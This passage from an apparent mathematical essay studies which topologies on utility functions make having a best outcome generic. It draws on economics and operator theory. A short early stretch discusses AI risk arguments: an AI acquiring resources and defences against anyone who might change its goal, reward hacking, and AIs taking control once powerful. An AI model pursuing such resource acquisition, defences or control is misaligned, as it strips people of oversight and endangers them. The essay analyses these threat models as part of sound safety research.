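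Uniform random draws and the pointwise topology give different answers about how often an agent dislikes a larger holding. Under the random draws, the share of the first N outcomes worth less than 0.01 converges to 1% as N grows. For a generic goal, the share does not converge. Any finite list of utilities can be followed by a run of zeros a hundred times as long, so a generic goal has infinitely many N at which more than 99% of the first N outcomes are worth less than 0.01. Because runs of ones are also possible, there are infinitely many other N at which more than 99% are worth more than 0.99. *Most numbers are not normal* (2021) establishes a similar result for digits. For a residual set of numbers, the digit frequencies keep returning close to every possible combination of values, whereas a number drawn at random almost surely has each digit equally often in the long run.

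### Spare resources and resources as means

One problem with the resource reading is that it doesn't let an agent leave any of the units it controls idle. Suppose instead that outcome k means *using* exactly k units, and that an agent that controls n units may leave some idle. Control of n units is then worth the largest of u(1), ..., u(n), which never falls as n grows. If the goal has no best outcome, this value rises infinitely many times. If outcome 100 is best, units beyond the hundredth add no value for the agent.

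In this version, most agents never run out of reasons to acquire resources under the pointwise topology, but most eventually do under the uniform topology. For topologies between these two, the result depends on how much weight remote outcomes receive. Neither proof establishes which notion of closeness suits questions of risk.

But an agent that never runs out of reasons to acquire more can still be content for a very long time. For a generic goal in the pointwise topology, there are infinitely many n at which an agent can do no better with any amount up to 1,000n units than with the best use of the first n. The proof again appends a long run of zeros to a finite list.

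The incentive can also be weak. With u(n) = 1 − 1/n, an agent that controls 100 units can gain less than 0.01 in utility, however many more it acquires. It would refuse any attempt to get more that carried a 1% chance of leaving it with one unit, which has utility 0. The lack of a best outcome does not determine how large a risk the agent would take, or how much harm it would do, for the next improvement.

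*Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues without using topology that an AI's goals will probably be insatiable. An AI with many different preferences will probably have at least one that can never be fully satisfied, and one is enough to make the whole set insatiable. For example, a person's desire for oxygen is easily satisfied, but their desire to improve the world may not be, so a person with both may still want more.

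The model can reproduce this argument. Suppose the value of one preference rises steadily to 1 at 10 units and stays there, while the value of another is 1 − 1/n at n units. A goal that weights the first by 0.99 and the second by 0.01 has no best outcome. This conclusion depends on the first preference levelling off. If its value drops to 0.9 beyond 10 units, the combined goal is worth 0.999 at 10 units and less than 0.902 at any larger holding, so 10 units is best. *If Anyone Builds It* in effect rules this case out by arguing that an AI can have both the resources of Earth and those elsewhere, so it need not choose between them. That is plausible for matter and energy, which an agent can divide among its aims or leave alone.

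Having a best outcome would not by itself make an agent safe. As in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, an agent can want resources as a means even if it doesn't value owning them. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a superintelligence that only wants a particular car to be red. It could still spend energy on becoming more certain that the car is red and on defences against anyone who might repaint it. The red car is a best outcome under the agent's utility function, and the extra resources raise its probability from, say, 0.999 to 0.9999. A model that defines outcome n as control of n units of resources cannot represent this motive, because it treats resources as ends.

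Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that satisfying an AI's unintended preferences, when doing so takes few resources, could plausibly be a good idea in some circumstances and might reduce reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. It also warns that the approach does not scale indefinitely, and that AIs with such preferences are "still at high risk of taking control" once they are vastly more powerful than humanity.

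## How weighting remote outcomes changes the verdict

The pointwise and uniform topologies on goals both come from distances of a single kind. Give each outcome n a positive weight a(n), keep all the weights below some fixed bound, and define

d(u, v) = sup over n of a(n)|u(n) − v(n)|.

This distance is the supremum, over all outcomes, of the disagreement at each outcome multiplied by that outcome's weight. It equals the uniform distance when every weight is 1. If outcome n has weight a(n) = 1/n, a disagreement of 0.5 about outcome 100 counts as only 0.005.

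When goals take values between 0 and 1, most of them have a best outcome if the infimum of the weights is positive, however small, and most have none if it is zero. The infimum is the largest number that no weight falls below.

### How much disagreement the weights tolerate

If v is within r of u, then |u(n) − v(n)| is less than r/a(n) at every outcome. Two values between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1, so an outcome whose weight a(n) is below r places no restriction on v. Suppose a(n) = 1/n and r = 0.01. The two goals must agree to within 0.01 at outcome 1, 0.1 at outcome 10 and 0.5 at outcome 50. From outcome 101 onward, they can disagree completely.

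Weights that tend to zero always give the pointwise topology on these goals. Let A be an upper bound on the weights, and consider the ball of radius r around u. Only finitely many outcomes have a weight of r/2 or more. If v is within r/(2A) of u at each of those, the weighted difference is at most r/2 at every outcome, so the ball contains a pointwise neighbourhood of u. Conversely, let a pointwise neighbourhood of u be defined by a finite list of outcomes and a margin ε, and let c be the smallest weight on the list. The neighbourhood then contains the ball of radius cε around u.

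If instead every weight is at least some c > 0, the weighted distance is between c and A times the uniform distance, so the two distances have the same open sets.

How fast the weights tend to zero does not affect which properties are generic. With weights 2⁻ⁿ, outcome 7 already has a weight below 0.01. With weights 1/(1 + log₁₀ n), the weight does not fall to 0.01 until n is 10⁹⁹. Both give the pointwise topology. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, prove that all decreasing weights that tend to zero give this topology on sequences with a common bound. They study recurrent neural networks with *fading memory*, which means that two input signals produce similar outputs if they are similar in the recent past, even if they differ greatly in the distant past. Weighted distances are the usual way to define this property. Grigoryeva and Ortega conclude that, for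 bounded inputs, fading memory does not determine how quickly a network forgets.

Summing the weighted differences, instead of taking their supremum, never gives the uniform topology. The sum is finite for every pair of goals only if the weights have a finite sum. In that case, all sufficiently late outcomes together contribute arbitrarily little, so the topology is again pointwise.

### Proof of the dichotomy

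The two cases above omit weights that neither tend to zero nor stay above a positive number. The proof for an infimum of zero has to cover those weights too.

The space of goals is complete under every weighted distance. Let u₁, u₂, u₃, ... be a Cauchy sequence of goals. Each outcome n has a positive weight a(n), so the values u₁(n), u₂(n), ... also form a Cauchy sequence and converge to a limit u(n) between 0 and 1. Given ε > 0, all large enough j and k satisfy a(n)|uⱼ(n) − uₖ(n)| < ε at every n. Letting k go to infinity gives a(n)|uⱼ(n) − u(n)| ≤ ε at every n, so the goals converge to u in the weighted distance. Because the space is complete, the Baire category theorem implies that no set of goals is both meager and residual.

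Now suppose the infimum of the weights is zero. The pointwise proof then needs a new argument only to show that the goals exceeding 1 − 1/m at some outcome are dense. Given a goal and a radius r, we can choose an outcome with a weight below r and raise its value to 1, which moves the goal by less than r. The other steps carry over because, at any given outcome, two goals have close values if the weighted distance between them is small enough. A generic goal therefore has no best outcome.

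If the infimum of the weights is positive, the topology is uniform, and the set of goals with no best outcome is nowhere dense by the clear-winner argument. This set is therefore residual exactly when the infimum is zero, and meager otherwise.

### Three choices of weights

If the weights are a(n) = 1/n, their infimum is zero and most goals have no best outcome. Adding 0.001 to every weight raises the infimum to 0.001, and most goals then have a best outcome, even though the distance between any two goals changes by at most 0.001.

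The second distance gives a different verdict only because of very small balls. Any ball of radius greater than 0.001 contains goals with no best outcome. We can construct one by choosing N so large that 0.001 + 1/N is less than the radius, setting the value of every outcome n after N to 1 − 1/n, and slightly lowering any earlier value that equals 1. Smaller balls can exclude such goals. One example is the ball of radius 0.0009 around the goal that assigns 1 to outcome 1 and 0 to every other outcome. Every goal in this ball assigns more than 0.999 to outcome 1 and less than 0.9 to every other outcome, so outcome 1 is always best.

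Replacing 0.001 with a billionth would lower the relevant scale to a billionth but leave the verdict the same. Stating the weights only to three decimal places, or only for the first million outcomes, would not be enough to determine which property is generic.

For the third example, let a(n) be 1 at odd outcomes and 1/n at even ones. The infimum is zero, so most goals have no best outcome, even though half the weights stay at 1. Close goals must nearly agree at every odd outcome but can disagree completely at remote even ones, so the topology is neither pointwise nor uniform. A generic goal does have a best *odd* outcome, because the clear-winner argument still works for the odd outcomes alone. But some even outcome beats it, another even outcome beats that one, and so on without end.

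Most goals still have no best outcome even if the outcomes with shrinking weights are much rarer than the even numbers, for example if the weights shrink only on outcomes numbered by powers of ten and equal 1 everywhere else. The numbering order doesn't matter either, since shuffling the outcomes along with their weights leaves the infimum of the weights unchanged. "Remote" here means only that an outcome has a low weight, whether because it is far in the future, improbable or hard to reach.

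### Allowing utilities of any size

So far every value has been between 0 and 1. This restriction loses little generality for a single bounded utility function, but for a space of utility functions, the allowed range of values can change the verdict or leave no verdict.

| Utility functions allowed | Weights tending to zero | Uniform distance |
|---|---|---|
| Values between 0 and 1 | Having no best outcome is generic | Having a best outcome is generic |
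| All bounded functions | Every property is generic | Having a best outcome is generic |
| All real functions | Depends on how the distance handles large differences | Neither is generic |

The first case is the space of all bounded functions, with weights that tend to zero. For each whole number M, let K_M be the set of functions with values between −M and M, which is the closed ball of radius M around the zero function in the uniform distance. Every bounded function belongs to some K_M, so the space is a countable union of these balls.

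Each ball K_M is nowhere dense in the weighted distance. It is closed, because a function with a value outside [-M, M] at some outcome still has one after a small enough change. It also contains no non-empty open set. Given any function in K_M and any r > 0, we can choose an outcome with a weight below r/(2M + 1) and change the function's value there to M + 1. The value changes by at most 2M + 1, so the function moves by less than r but leaves K_M.

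The whole space is therefore meager, like the rationals. Every set in it is then both meager and residual, so having a best outcome and having none are both generic.

The space is not a Baire space because it is not complete. With weights 1/n, let uₖ(n) be √n for the first k outcomes and 0 afterwards. Two of these functions that agree up to outcome k are at most 1/√(k + 1) apart, so the sequence is Cauchy. Its only possible limit is √n, which is unbounded and therefore not in the space.

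The problem arises only when each function is bounded but no single bound covers all of them. If all values must lie between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, for example, the space is complete and most functions have no best outcome, by the same proof as for values between 0 and 1.

The uniform distance does not require the functions to share a common bound. The space of bounded functions is complete under this distance, and raising the value of one nearly best outcome by a small amount t still makes it clearly the best, so most bounded functions have a best outcome.

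If we allow all real functions, bounded or not, the largest difference between two functions can be infinite, so we count any uniform distance above 1 as 1. This doesn't change which functions are close. Every function within 1/3 of u(n) = n increases at every step, so it has no best outcome. Every function within 1/3 of u(n) = −n has outcome 1 as its best. The set of functions with a best outcome and the set of functions without one therefore each contain a non-empty open set. Because the space is complete, neither set is meager, so neither having a best outcome nor lacking one is generic.

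This split depends on whether a function is bounded above. A function with no upper bound has no best outcome, and no uniformly small change can give it one. Most functions that are bounded above do have a best outcome, by the clear-winner argument.

With weights tending to zero, the verdict for all real functions depends on whether we cap large differences before or after applying the weights. One option is to cap each difference at 1 first. Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that this kind of distance is complete and gives the pointwise topology on all sequences. In this topology, for every m, the functions that exceed m somewhere form an open dense set, so a generic function is unbounded above and has no best outcome.

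The other option is to apply the weights first and cap the result. With weights 1/n, every function within 1/2 of u(n) = n has a value above n/2 at each outcome n, so it has no best outcome. Every function within 1/2 of u(n) = −n falls without limit, so it has a best outcome. This distance is also complete, and again neither having a best outcome nor lacking one is generic. *Differentiable reservoir computing* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2019) studies a closely related space, the sequences whose weighted differences from zero stay bounded, and shows that every ball in it contains unbounded sequences. The choice of weights also affects closeness here, although it made no difference under a common bound. The functions that give k to outcome k and 0 to the rest approach the zero function as k grows if the weights are 1/n², but stay at distance 1 from it if the weights are 1/n.

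Bounded utilities also avoid a separate problem with infinite expected utility. If u(n) = 2ⁿ, a lottery that gives outcome n with probability 2⁻ⁿ has infinite expected utility, and so does the same lottery with any finite prize added. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer the better lottery. Someone who rejects unbounded utilities for this reason still has to choose whether all utility functions share one bound or each has its own. If the weights tend to zero, "most goals" is meaningful only with a shared bound.

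### Impatience in economics

Economists encountered the same topologies when they began to study choices over an infinite future. They compare *consumption streams*, which are infinite lists of how much an agent consumes in each period. They usually assume that preferences are *continuous*, meaning that if an agent strictly prefers stream x to stream y, it still does after any small enough change to either. The topology determines which changes count as small. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) works out the consequences of continuity for both the product topology (another name for the pointwise topology) and the topology defined by the largest difference between two streams in any one period.

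Some topologies force every agent with continuous preferences to be impatient. Raut (1986), in *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first showing this. Brown and Lewis (1981), in *Myopic Economic Agents*, then defined topologies that "discount" the future or improbable events. They call an agent *myopic* if, whenever it prefers x to y, it still prefers x when we add any fixed bonus to y, provided the bonus starts late enough.

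Suppose stream x provides 1.1 units in every period and stream y provides 1, and the agent discounts each period by a factor of 0.9, counting from period 0. Then x is worth 11 and y is worth 10. Adding a bonus of 1,000 units per period to y would make y far better if the bonus started at once, but a bonus that starts in period 88 or later adds less than 1 to y's value, so the agent still prefers x.

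Continuity gives the same result without any formula for discounting. If the weights tend to zero, the weighted distance between y and y with a bonus starting in period n tends to zero as n grows. A continuous preference that ranks y below x must therefore also rank y with the bonus below x once n is large enough. This argument fails in the uniform distance, where y with the bonus stays 1,000 away from y however late the bonus starts. Preferences that are continuous in the uniform topology can still be impatient, though. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026) point out in *Future-blindness and the product topology* that the ordinary discounted sum is continuous in that topology too.

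Brown and Lewis also identified the finest myopic topology among the locally convex ones that economists use. On bounded streams, the distances sup a(n)|x(n) − y(n)|, taken over all weights tending to zero, together generate this topology. Andrade and colleagues prove a matching result for the product topology, which requires a more extreme disregard for the future. An agent with preferences continuous in the product topology must eventually ignore a late bonus, however fast the bonus grows with the delay. A discounting agent need not ignore such a bonus. If period n has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, a bonus of 2ᵏ⁺¹ per period that starts after period k is always worth exactly 1. When all streams have a common bound, such growing bonuses are impossible and the two topologies coincide, just as all weights tending to zero give the same topology on goals with values between 0 and 1.

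Impatience also affects whether a market equilibrium exists in these models. Raut, extending a theorem of Aloisio Araujo, describes an economy with two agents. The first cares only about the infinitely remote future, so its consumption over any finite time doesn't matter to it. The second values consumption in every period. The first agent can always give up a little more without becoming worse off, so a stable division would leave it with nothing. But it would be better off keeping what it started with, so there is no stable division and no market equilibrium. Preferences like the first agent's are continuous in the uniform topology but not in a myopic one.

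Those who want to treat all generations alike object instead to myopic topologies. Lauwers (1997), in *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, finds that these topologies conflict with equity between generations, and that the uniform topology is the one to consider if equity is the aim. He adds that a space of infinite streams has no natural topology, so "the content of continuity is manipulable". Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that some complete rankings treat infinitely many generations equally. Andrade and colleagues quote his remark that a continuity assumption "also reflects a value judgement".

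The economists' theorems do not carry over directly to goals. They concern which preferences are continuous under a topology on the things an agent ranks, whereas the dichotomy concerns which sets of utility functions are large under a topology on the functions themselves. A goal can be extremely patient and still belong to a space with shrinking weights. In both cases, though, the choice of weights settles how much remote differences matter before any theorem is proved. With weights 1/n, two agents can count as close even if one is indifferent to amounts of a resource beyond 100 units and the other has strong preferences about them. This tolerance is reasonable if neither agent could ever control more than 100 units, but not if the danger lies in what they would do with a million.

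Treating all outcomes alike, as advocates of equity treat generations, does not settle whether most goals have a best outcome, because the requirement can be read in two ways. The stricter reading is that rearranging the outcomes must leave distances between utility functions unchanged. A weighted distance satisfies this only if all the weights are equal, which gives the uniform topology, under which most goals have a best outcome. The weaker reading is that rearrangements must preserve which sets are open. The pointwise topology also satisfies this, since weights that tend to zero still do so when shuffled, and the weaker reading is therefore compatible with either verdict.

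Another approach in economics starts from the preference rather than the topology. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) characterises the smallest topology that makes a given ranking of streams continuous, and uses it to find positive counterparts to the impossibility theorems of Diamond, Svensson and others. The corresponding step for goals would be to derive the weights from facts about the agent's situation, such as which outcomes it can bring about and how reliably.

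## When two topologies agree about what is generic

Two topologies on the same set of goals can differ greatly and still make exactly the same properties generic. They can also disagree, as the pointwise and uniform topologies do about whether having a best outcome is generic. Knowing that one topology is finer than the other doesn't tell us whether they agree.

### What a finer topology changes

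A finer topology makes it easier for a set to be open but harder for it to be dense, so refining the topology can make a property generic or stop it being generic.

For example, having a value above 2/3 at some outcome is generic in the pointwise topology but not in the uniform one, where every goal in some ball around the indifferent goal lacks this property. Having a clear winner is generic only in the uniform topology.

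The set of generic properties can grow and then shrink as the topology gets finer. In the coarsest topology, the only open sets are the empty set and the whole space. Every non-empty set is dense, so only the empty set is meager, and a property is generic only if every goal has it. In the pointwise topology, which is finer, many more properties are generic, such as having no ties. In the finest topology, where every set is open, a property is again generic only if every goal has it.

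### Topologies with the same dense sets

Grivaux and colleagues call two topologies *similar* if they have the same dense sets, and they give a short proof that similar topologies have the same residual sets. A set *has interior* if it contains a non-empty open set, which is true exactly when its complement is not dense. Similar topologies therefore agree about which sets have interior. This determines which sets are nowhere dense, because a set E is nowhere dense exactly when every set with interior has a subset that also has interior and is disjoint from E. Similar topologies therefore have the same nowhere dense sets, and so the same meager and residual sets.

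Equivalently, two topologies are similar exactly when every non-empty open set of each contains a non-empty open set of the other. This condition is often easier to check.

Similar topologies can have very different notions of closeness. Grivaux and colleagues give as one example the Sorgenfrey topology on the real line, whose basic open sets are the half-open intervals that include their left end but not their right. Each of these contains an ordinary open interval, and each open interval contains a half-open one, so the Sorgenfrey topology is similar to the usual topology. But the numbers 1 − 1/n approach 1 in the usual topology and not in the Sorgenfrey topology, where the half-open interval from 1 to 2 is a neighbourhood of 1 that contains none of them.

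The pointwise and uniform topologies on goals fail the test. The uniform ball of radius 1/4 around the indifferent goal contains no non-empty pointwise open set, because every such set leaves the utility of some outcome unrestricted.

The pointwise and uniform topologies are similar on a smaller space of goals, where no value is negative and the values of each goal add up to at most 1. They are still different topologies on this space, because the goals that assign 1 to outcome n and 0 to the rest approach the zero goal pointwise but not uniformly as n grows. To show that the topologies are similar, take a uniform ball of radius r around any goal u.

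1. Bring the total of u up to exactly 1 by spreading the missing amount over so many outcomes that no value rises by more than r/2. Call the result v.
2. Choose N so large that the first N values of v add up to more than 1 − r/8.
3. Let w be any goal whose first N values are each within r/(8N) of v's. They add up to more than 1 − r/4, so every later value of w is below r/4. Every later value of v is below r/8.
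4. So w differs from v by less than r/4 at every outcome, and from u by less than r.

The goals w form a non-empty pointwise open set inside the ball. Conversely, every pointwise open set is uniformly open, so the two topologies are similar and have the same generic properties.

A third distance on this space gives a different result from the pointwise and uniform topologies. In the pointwise topology, the goals whose total exceeds 1 − 1/m form an open dense set for every m, so a generic goal has a total of exactly 1. The same is therefore true in the uniform topology. But if we measure distance by the sum of the differences, the goals with a total of exactly 1 form a closed set, and multiplying such a goal by 0.999 moves it only 0.001 and takes it out of the set. A total of exactly 1 is therefore exceptional under this distance. The space is complete in all three cases.

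Grivaux and colleagues prove a related result for infinite lists of numbers whose absolute values, raised to a fixed power p ≥ 1, add up to at most 1. On this space, all the weighted distances they consider have the same dense sets as long as the infimum of the weights is zero, even when neither of the topologies being compared is finer than the other. An infimum of zero is not enough for goals that only have to take values between 0 and 1. Whether a generic goal of this kind has a best odd outcome depends on whether the weights are 1/n at every outcome or shrink only at even outcomes.

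Topologies can have the same residual sets without having the same dense sets. Grivaux and colleagues show this by taking the usual topology on the real line and adding the set of irrational numbers as an open set, along with the other open sets this requires. The rationals are no longer dense, since they miss the irrationals, but the meager sets stay the same:

1. Let F be a closed, nowhere dense set in the usual topology. It is still closed in the new one. If it had interior there, it would contain all the irrationals in some open interval. Being closed in the usual topology, it would then contain the whole interval, which is impossible.
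2. Every closed set in the new topology consists of a set that is closed in the usual topology together with some rationals. If it has no interior in the new topology, the usual closed part has none in the usual topology. The rationals are countable, so the whole set is meager in the usual topology.

The same argument works for goals if we start from the pointwise topology and declare the set of untied goals open. The tied goals are then no longer dense, but the same properties are generic as before.

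### Linear maps on Hilbert space

The best-studied case of disagreement is the contractions mentioned in the first section, the linear maps on a Hilbert space that never lengthen a vector. A Hilbert space can be pictured as the set of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Each list is a vector, and its length is the square root of that sum. An *isometry* is a contraction that preserves every length, and the unitary maps are the reversible isometries. The *adjoint* of a map comes from swapping the rows and columns of its infinite table of coefficients and taking complex conjugates.

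Eisner and Mátrai compare several topologies on the set of all contractions. The table lists four of them, from coarsest to finest.

| Topology | Maps Tₙ approach T when | A generic contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Each entry of Tₙx approaches the same entry of Tx, for every vector x | Is unitary |
| Strong | The length of Tₙx − Tx tends to 0, for every x | Is a copy of one backward shift |
| Strong-star | The maps and their adjoints both converge strongly | Is neither an isometry nor the adjoint of one |
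| Norm | The length of Tₙx − Tx tends to 0 uniformly over all x of length 1 | Has no comparable description |

Three sequences of maps show how the topologies differ. The first moves every entry of a list n places later and fills the gap with zeros. As n grows, these maps approach the zero map weakly, because the entry in any given position eventually becomes 0, but not strongly, because they preserve the list's norm. The second deletes the first n entries and moves the rest forward. These maps approach the zero map strongly, because the norm of what remains tends to 0, but not in the strong-star topology, because their adjoints are the maps in the first sequence. The third replaces the first n entries with zeros and leaves the rest in place. These maps approach the zero map in the strong-star topology but not in norm, because each leaves some vectors of norm 1 unchanged.

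Grivaux and colleagues explain the weak result by looking for *points of continuity*. These are contractions T for which every strong-star neighbourhood of T contains a weak neighbourhood of T, so any contraction close enough to T in the weak topology is also close to T in the strong-star topology.

These points are residual in the weak topology. The strong-star topology has a countable base, and each set in the base is a union of countably many weakly closed sets. A weakly closed set minus its weak interior is nowhere dense, so a generic contraction lies outside all of these differences. Whenever such a contraction lies in a base set, it therefore lies in the weak interior of one of the closed sets that form that base set, so it is a point of continuity.

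Every point of continuity is unitary. Any contraction is a weak limit of unitary maps. At a point of continuity, these unitary maps also converge in the strong-star topology, and a strong-star limit of unitary maps is unitary. A generic contraction in the weak topology is therefore unitary.

In the strong topology, isometries are rare. For example, the zero map has a strong neighbourhood of contractions that shorten one chosen vector by more than half. Eisner and Mátrai show that a generic contraction has an isometric adjoint, shrinks every vector towards zero when applied repeatedly, and sends an infinite-dimensional space of vectors to zero. By a classical decomposition theorem, any contraction with these three properties is a copy of the backward shift, meaning that the two are the same up to a change of coordinates. Any two generic contractions in the strong topology are therefore copies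 of each other, whereas in the weak topology the copies of any one contraction form a meager set.

Refining the weak topology does not always change the generic properties. Eisner and Mátrai also study a topology between the weak and strong topologies, in which Tₙ converges to T when every power of Tₙ converges weakly to the same power of T. Unitary maps are residual in this topology too, and on them it coincides with the weak topology, so the two topologies have the same generic properties.

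For one property, what is generic in the weak topology is the opposite of what is generic in the strong topology. A contraction is *weakly stable* if, when we apply it repeatedly to any vector, every entry of the result tends to 0. Eisner and Mátrai observe that the weakly stable contractions are meager in the weak topology but include a residual set in the strong topology, namely the contractions that shrink every vector towards zero when applied repeatedly. If we relax the definition, roughly by letting the entries stay away from 0 at a sparse set of steps, the resulting "almost" weakly stable contractions are residual even in the weak topology, according to *An Exposition on Weak Stability of Operators* (2024).

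Grivaux and colleagues report that for a generic contraction T in the strong-star topology, some vector x has an *orbit* x, 2Tx, 4T²x, ... that comes arbitrarily close to every vector in the space, and that the adjoint of T has the same property. An isometry cannot have this property, because the vectors in its orbit double in length at every step and so never come arbitrarily close to a vector shorter than x.

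The norm topology is the only one of the four that is not separable. Eisner and Mátrai suggest that it is fine enough for many incompatible properties to hold on non-meager sets. For instance, the set of reversible maps contains a non-empty open set, and so does the set of maps that send some non-zero vector to zero. Neither property is therefore generic.

Some properties are still generic in the norm topology, and one of them closely resembles having a best outcome. A map *attains its norm* if it sends some vector of length 1 to a vector at least as long as the image of any other vector of length 1. Grivaux and colleagues cite a theorem of Bourgain which implies that, in the norm topology, a generic contraction attains its norm at a single vector, apart from multiples of it. They prove that in the strong-star topology a generic contraction does not attain its norm. As with goals, a small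 change in the finer topology can create a best option that further small changes don't remove, while in the coarser topology no finite list of conditions rules out a better option.

### A sequence space where the topologies agree

Changing how we measure length can remove the disagreement. Suppose the length of a list of real numbers is the cube root of the sum of the cubes of its entries, ignoring signs. Grivaux and colleagues prove that on the contractions of the space of these lists, the weak topology, the strong-star topology and every topology between them have the same dense sets, and therefore the same generic properties.

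The proof again uses points of continuity. In a Hilbert space, if a contraction preserves the lengths of enough vectors to span the space, it must be an isometry. With exponent 3, it need not be. Consider the map that sends a pair (a, b) to (a + b, a − b) divided by 2^(2/3). It preserves the lengths of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which span the plane, but shortens (1, 0) to about 0.79. It never lengthens a pair, because for a ≥ b ≥ 0

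4(a³ + b³) − (a + b)³ − (a − b)³ = 2(a − b)²(a + 2b) ≥ 0,

and the other cases follow by changing signs or swapping a and b.

Suppose a contraction T preserves the length of a vector z. No other contraction can send z to a vector longer than Tz, and any contraction weakly close enough to T must send z to a vector close to Tz in length and direction. If such vectors span the space, weak closeness to T therefore implies strong closeness. Grivaux and colleagues show that contractions of this kind are dense in the strong topology, which makes the weak and strong topologies similar. They had earlier proved that the strong and strong-star topologies are similar for every exponent above 2.

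The full result covers only the real spaces with exponents 3 and 3/2. Grivaux and colleagues are tempted to conjecture that it also holds for real spaces with any other exponent between 1 and infinity except 2, but they decline to conjecture this for complex spaces.

The pointwise and uniform topologies on goals are so far apart that the identity map from the first to the second is continuous at no goal. Every pointwise neighbourhood of a goal contains another goal that differs from it by at least 1/2 at some outcome. The argument that points of continuity are residual among contractions does not apply here, because the uniform topology has no countable base.

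### Almost any set of goals can be generic

We can narrow the choice of topology by requiring it to preserve the *measurable* sets of goals, the sets we can build from pointwise open sets by taking complements and countable unions. Probability distributions over goals assign probabilities to these sets. We might also require the topology to be Polish, so that the Baire category theorem applies.

These two requirements allow almost any verdict about which goals are generic. If a measurable set of goals is uncountable, some Polish topology with the same measurable sets makes it residual. The proof uses the Borel isomorphism theorem, a standard result in Kechris's textbook *Classical Descriptive Set Theory* (1995). The theorem gives a one-to-one correspondence between any two uncountable measurable subsets of Polish spaces, and this correspondence preserves measurable sets in both directions.

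1. Let A be the set of goals that we want to make residual. Suppose first that its complement is uncountable.
2. Match the complement of A with the Cantor set, and match A with the rest of the interval from 0 to 1. Together, these give a correspondence between all goals and all points of the interval.
3. Call a set of goals open if the matching set of points is open in the interval. This topology is Polish and has the same measurable sets as before.
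4. The Cantor set is nowhere dense in the interval, so the complement of A is nowhere dense in the new topology.

If the complement of A is countable, we can match it with a countable part of the Cantor set instead.

The goals with a best outcome form an uncountable measurable set, and so do the goals without one. Each set is therefore residual in some Polish topology with the usual measurable sets. The set of goals that give outcome 1 a value of exactly 1/2 is also residual in some such topology, even though it is nowhere dense in both the pointwise and uniform topologies.

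Even a countably infinite set of goals can be residual. We can build an example by taking the Cantor set and adding the midpoint of each interval removed in its construction. In this space, each midpoint has a neighbourhood that contains no other point, and every point of the Cantor set has midpoints arbitrarily close to it. The midpoints therefore form a countable, open dense set. If we match them one-to-one with the goals that give 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest, and match the points of the Cantor set with all other goals, those single-outcome goals are residual in the resulting topology.

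These topologies are not based on the values that goals assign. Two goals are close when the points matched to them are close, and the matching can be arbitrary. Any argument for a particular verdict about what is generic therefore needs conditions more closely tied to what the goals are.

### Conditions that select the pointwise topology

On the space of all real functions of countably many outcomes, three conditions together leave only the pointwise topology:

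- The topology is Polish.
- Addition and subtraction of functions are continuous.
- For each outcome n, the rule that takes u to its value u(n) is measurable.

The pointwise topology meets all three. The real line is Polish, and a countable product of Polish spaces is Polish, as *Generic properties of topological groups* (2022) notes.

A theorem of Pettis implies that no other topology does so. Rosendal and Solecki, in *Automatic continuity of homomorphisms and fixed points on metric compacta*, state it for *Polish groups*, which are groups with a Polish topology that makes their operations continuous. If a measurable map from a Polish group to a separable group preserves the group operation, then it is continuous.

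The proof for the value at a single outcome n starts by covering the real line with countably many intervals of length ε. For each interval, the functions whose value at n lies in it form a measurable set, and these countably many sets cover the space. By the Baire category theorem, one of them, P, is not meager. Because P is measurable, it contains all but a meager part of some non-empty open set U. If a function g is close enough to zero, U overlaps with U shifted by g. P and P shifted by g each contain all but a meager part of the overlap, so some function x has both x and x − g in P. The values x(n) and x(n) − g(n) lie in the same interval, so g(n) is at most ε in size. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, functions close enough to zero have values close to zero at n. By addition, the same holds around every other function.

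Any topology that meets the three conditions is therefore at least as fine as the pointwise one. This means the identity map from that topology to the pointwise one is continuous. It is also one-to-one, and both spaces are Polish, so its inverse is measurable. Pettis's theorem then implies that the inverse is continuous, so the two topologies are the same.

Requiring a Polish topology means requiring both completeness and separability. Completeness makes the space a Baire space, without which "most goals" may mean nothing. Separability is mainly a convenience that lets mathematicians approximate every goal by members of a countable list. It doesn't reflect any view about which goals are alike. Yet requiring it rules out the uniform topology, which meets all the other demands if we cap distances at 1.

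The condition on addition requires that if two agents have close goals and both come to care about something else in the same way, their new goals are also close. *Automatic continuity of group operations* (1998) proves a theorem that lets us weaken this condition when the topology is separable, comes from a metric and makes the space a Baire space. It is then enough that adding each fixed function is continuous.

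Whether closeness should work this way depends on what we use it for. Suppose leaving some resources alone is worth 0.50 to two agents, and seizing them is worth 0.51 to one and 0.49 to the other. The agents act differently. If we lower the value of seizing by 1 for both, they act alike, although the difference between their utility functions has not changed. Someone who cares about behaviour might want closeness to change here. But without the condition on addition, the arbitrary topologies of the previous subsection are allowed again.

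Requiring u(n) to be measurable for every outcome n ties the topology to the values the functions assign to outcomes. Assuming the axiom of choice, there is a one-to-one correspondence between these functions and the real numbers that preserves addition. Carrying over the usual topology of the real line gives a Polish topology in which addition is continuous. This topology differs from the pointwise one, so u(n) is not measurable for some outcome n. A probability distribution on the new measurable sets might then assign no probability to the event that u(n) exceeds 0.9. The requirement can be weakened slightly, because Rosendal (2019) proved in *Continuity of universally measurable homomorphisms* that a homomorphism between Polish groups is continuous if it is measurable once each probability distribution is extended to all subsets of its sets of probability zero.

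On the space of all bounded utility functions, by contrast, no topology meets the three conditions. Suppose one did. Pettis's theorem would again make the value at each outcome continuous, so for each whole number M the functions with values between −M and M would form a closed set. By the Baire category theorem, one of these sets would contain a non-empty open set. The differences between members of that open set would form a neighbourhood of zero, with values between −2M and 2M. Because the topology is separable, countably many shifted copies of this neighbourhood would cover the space. Now take, for each set of outcomes, the function that gives 5M to its members and 0 to the rest. Any two of these functions differ by 5M at some outcome, but two members of one shifted copy differ by at most 4M at every outcome, so each copy contains at most one of these functions. There are uncountably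 many of them, so countably many copies cannot cover the space.

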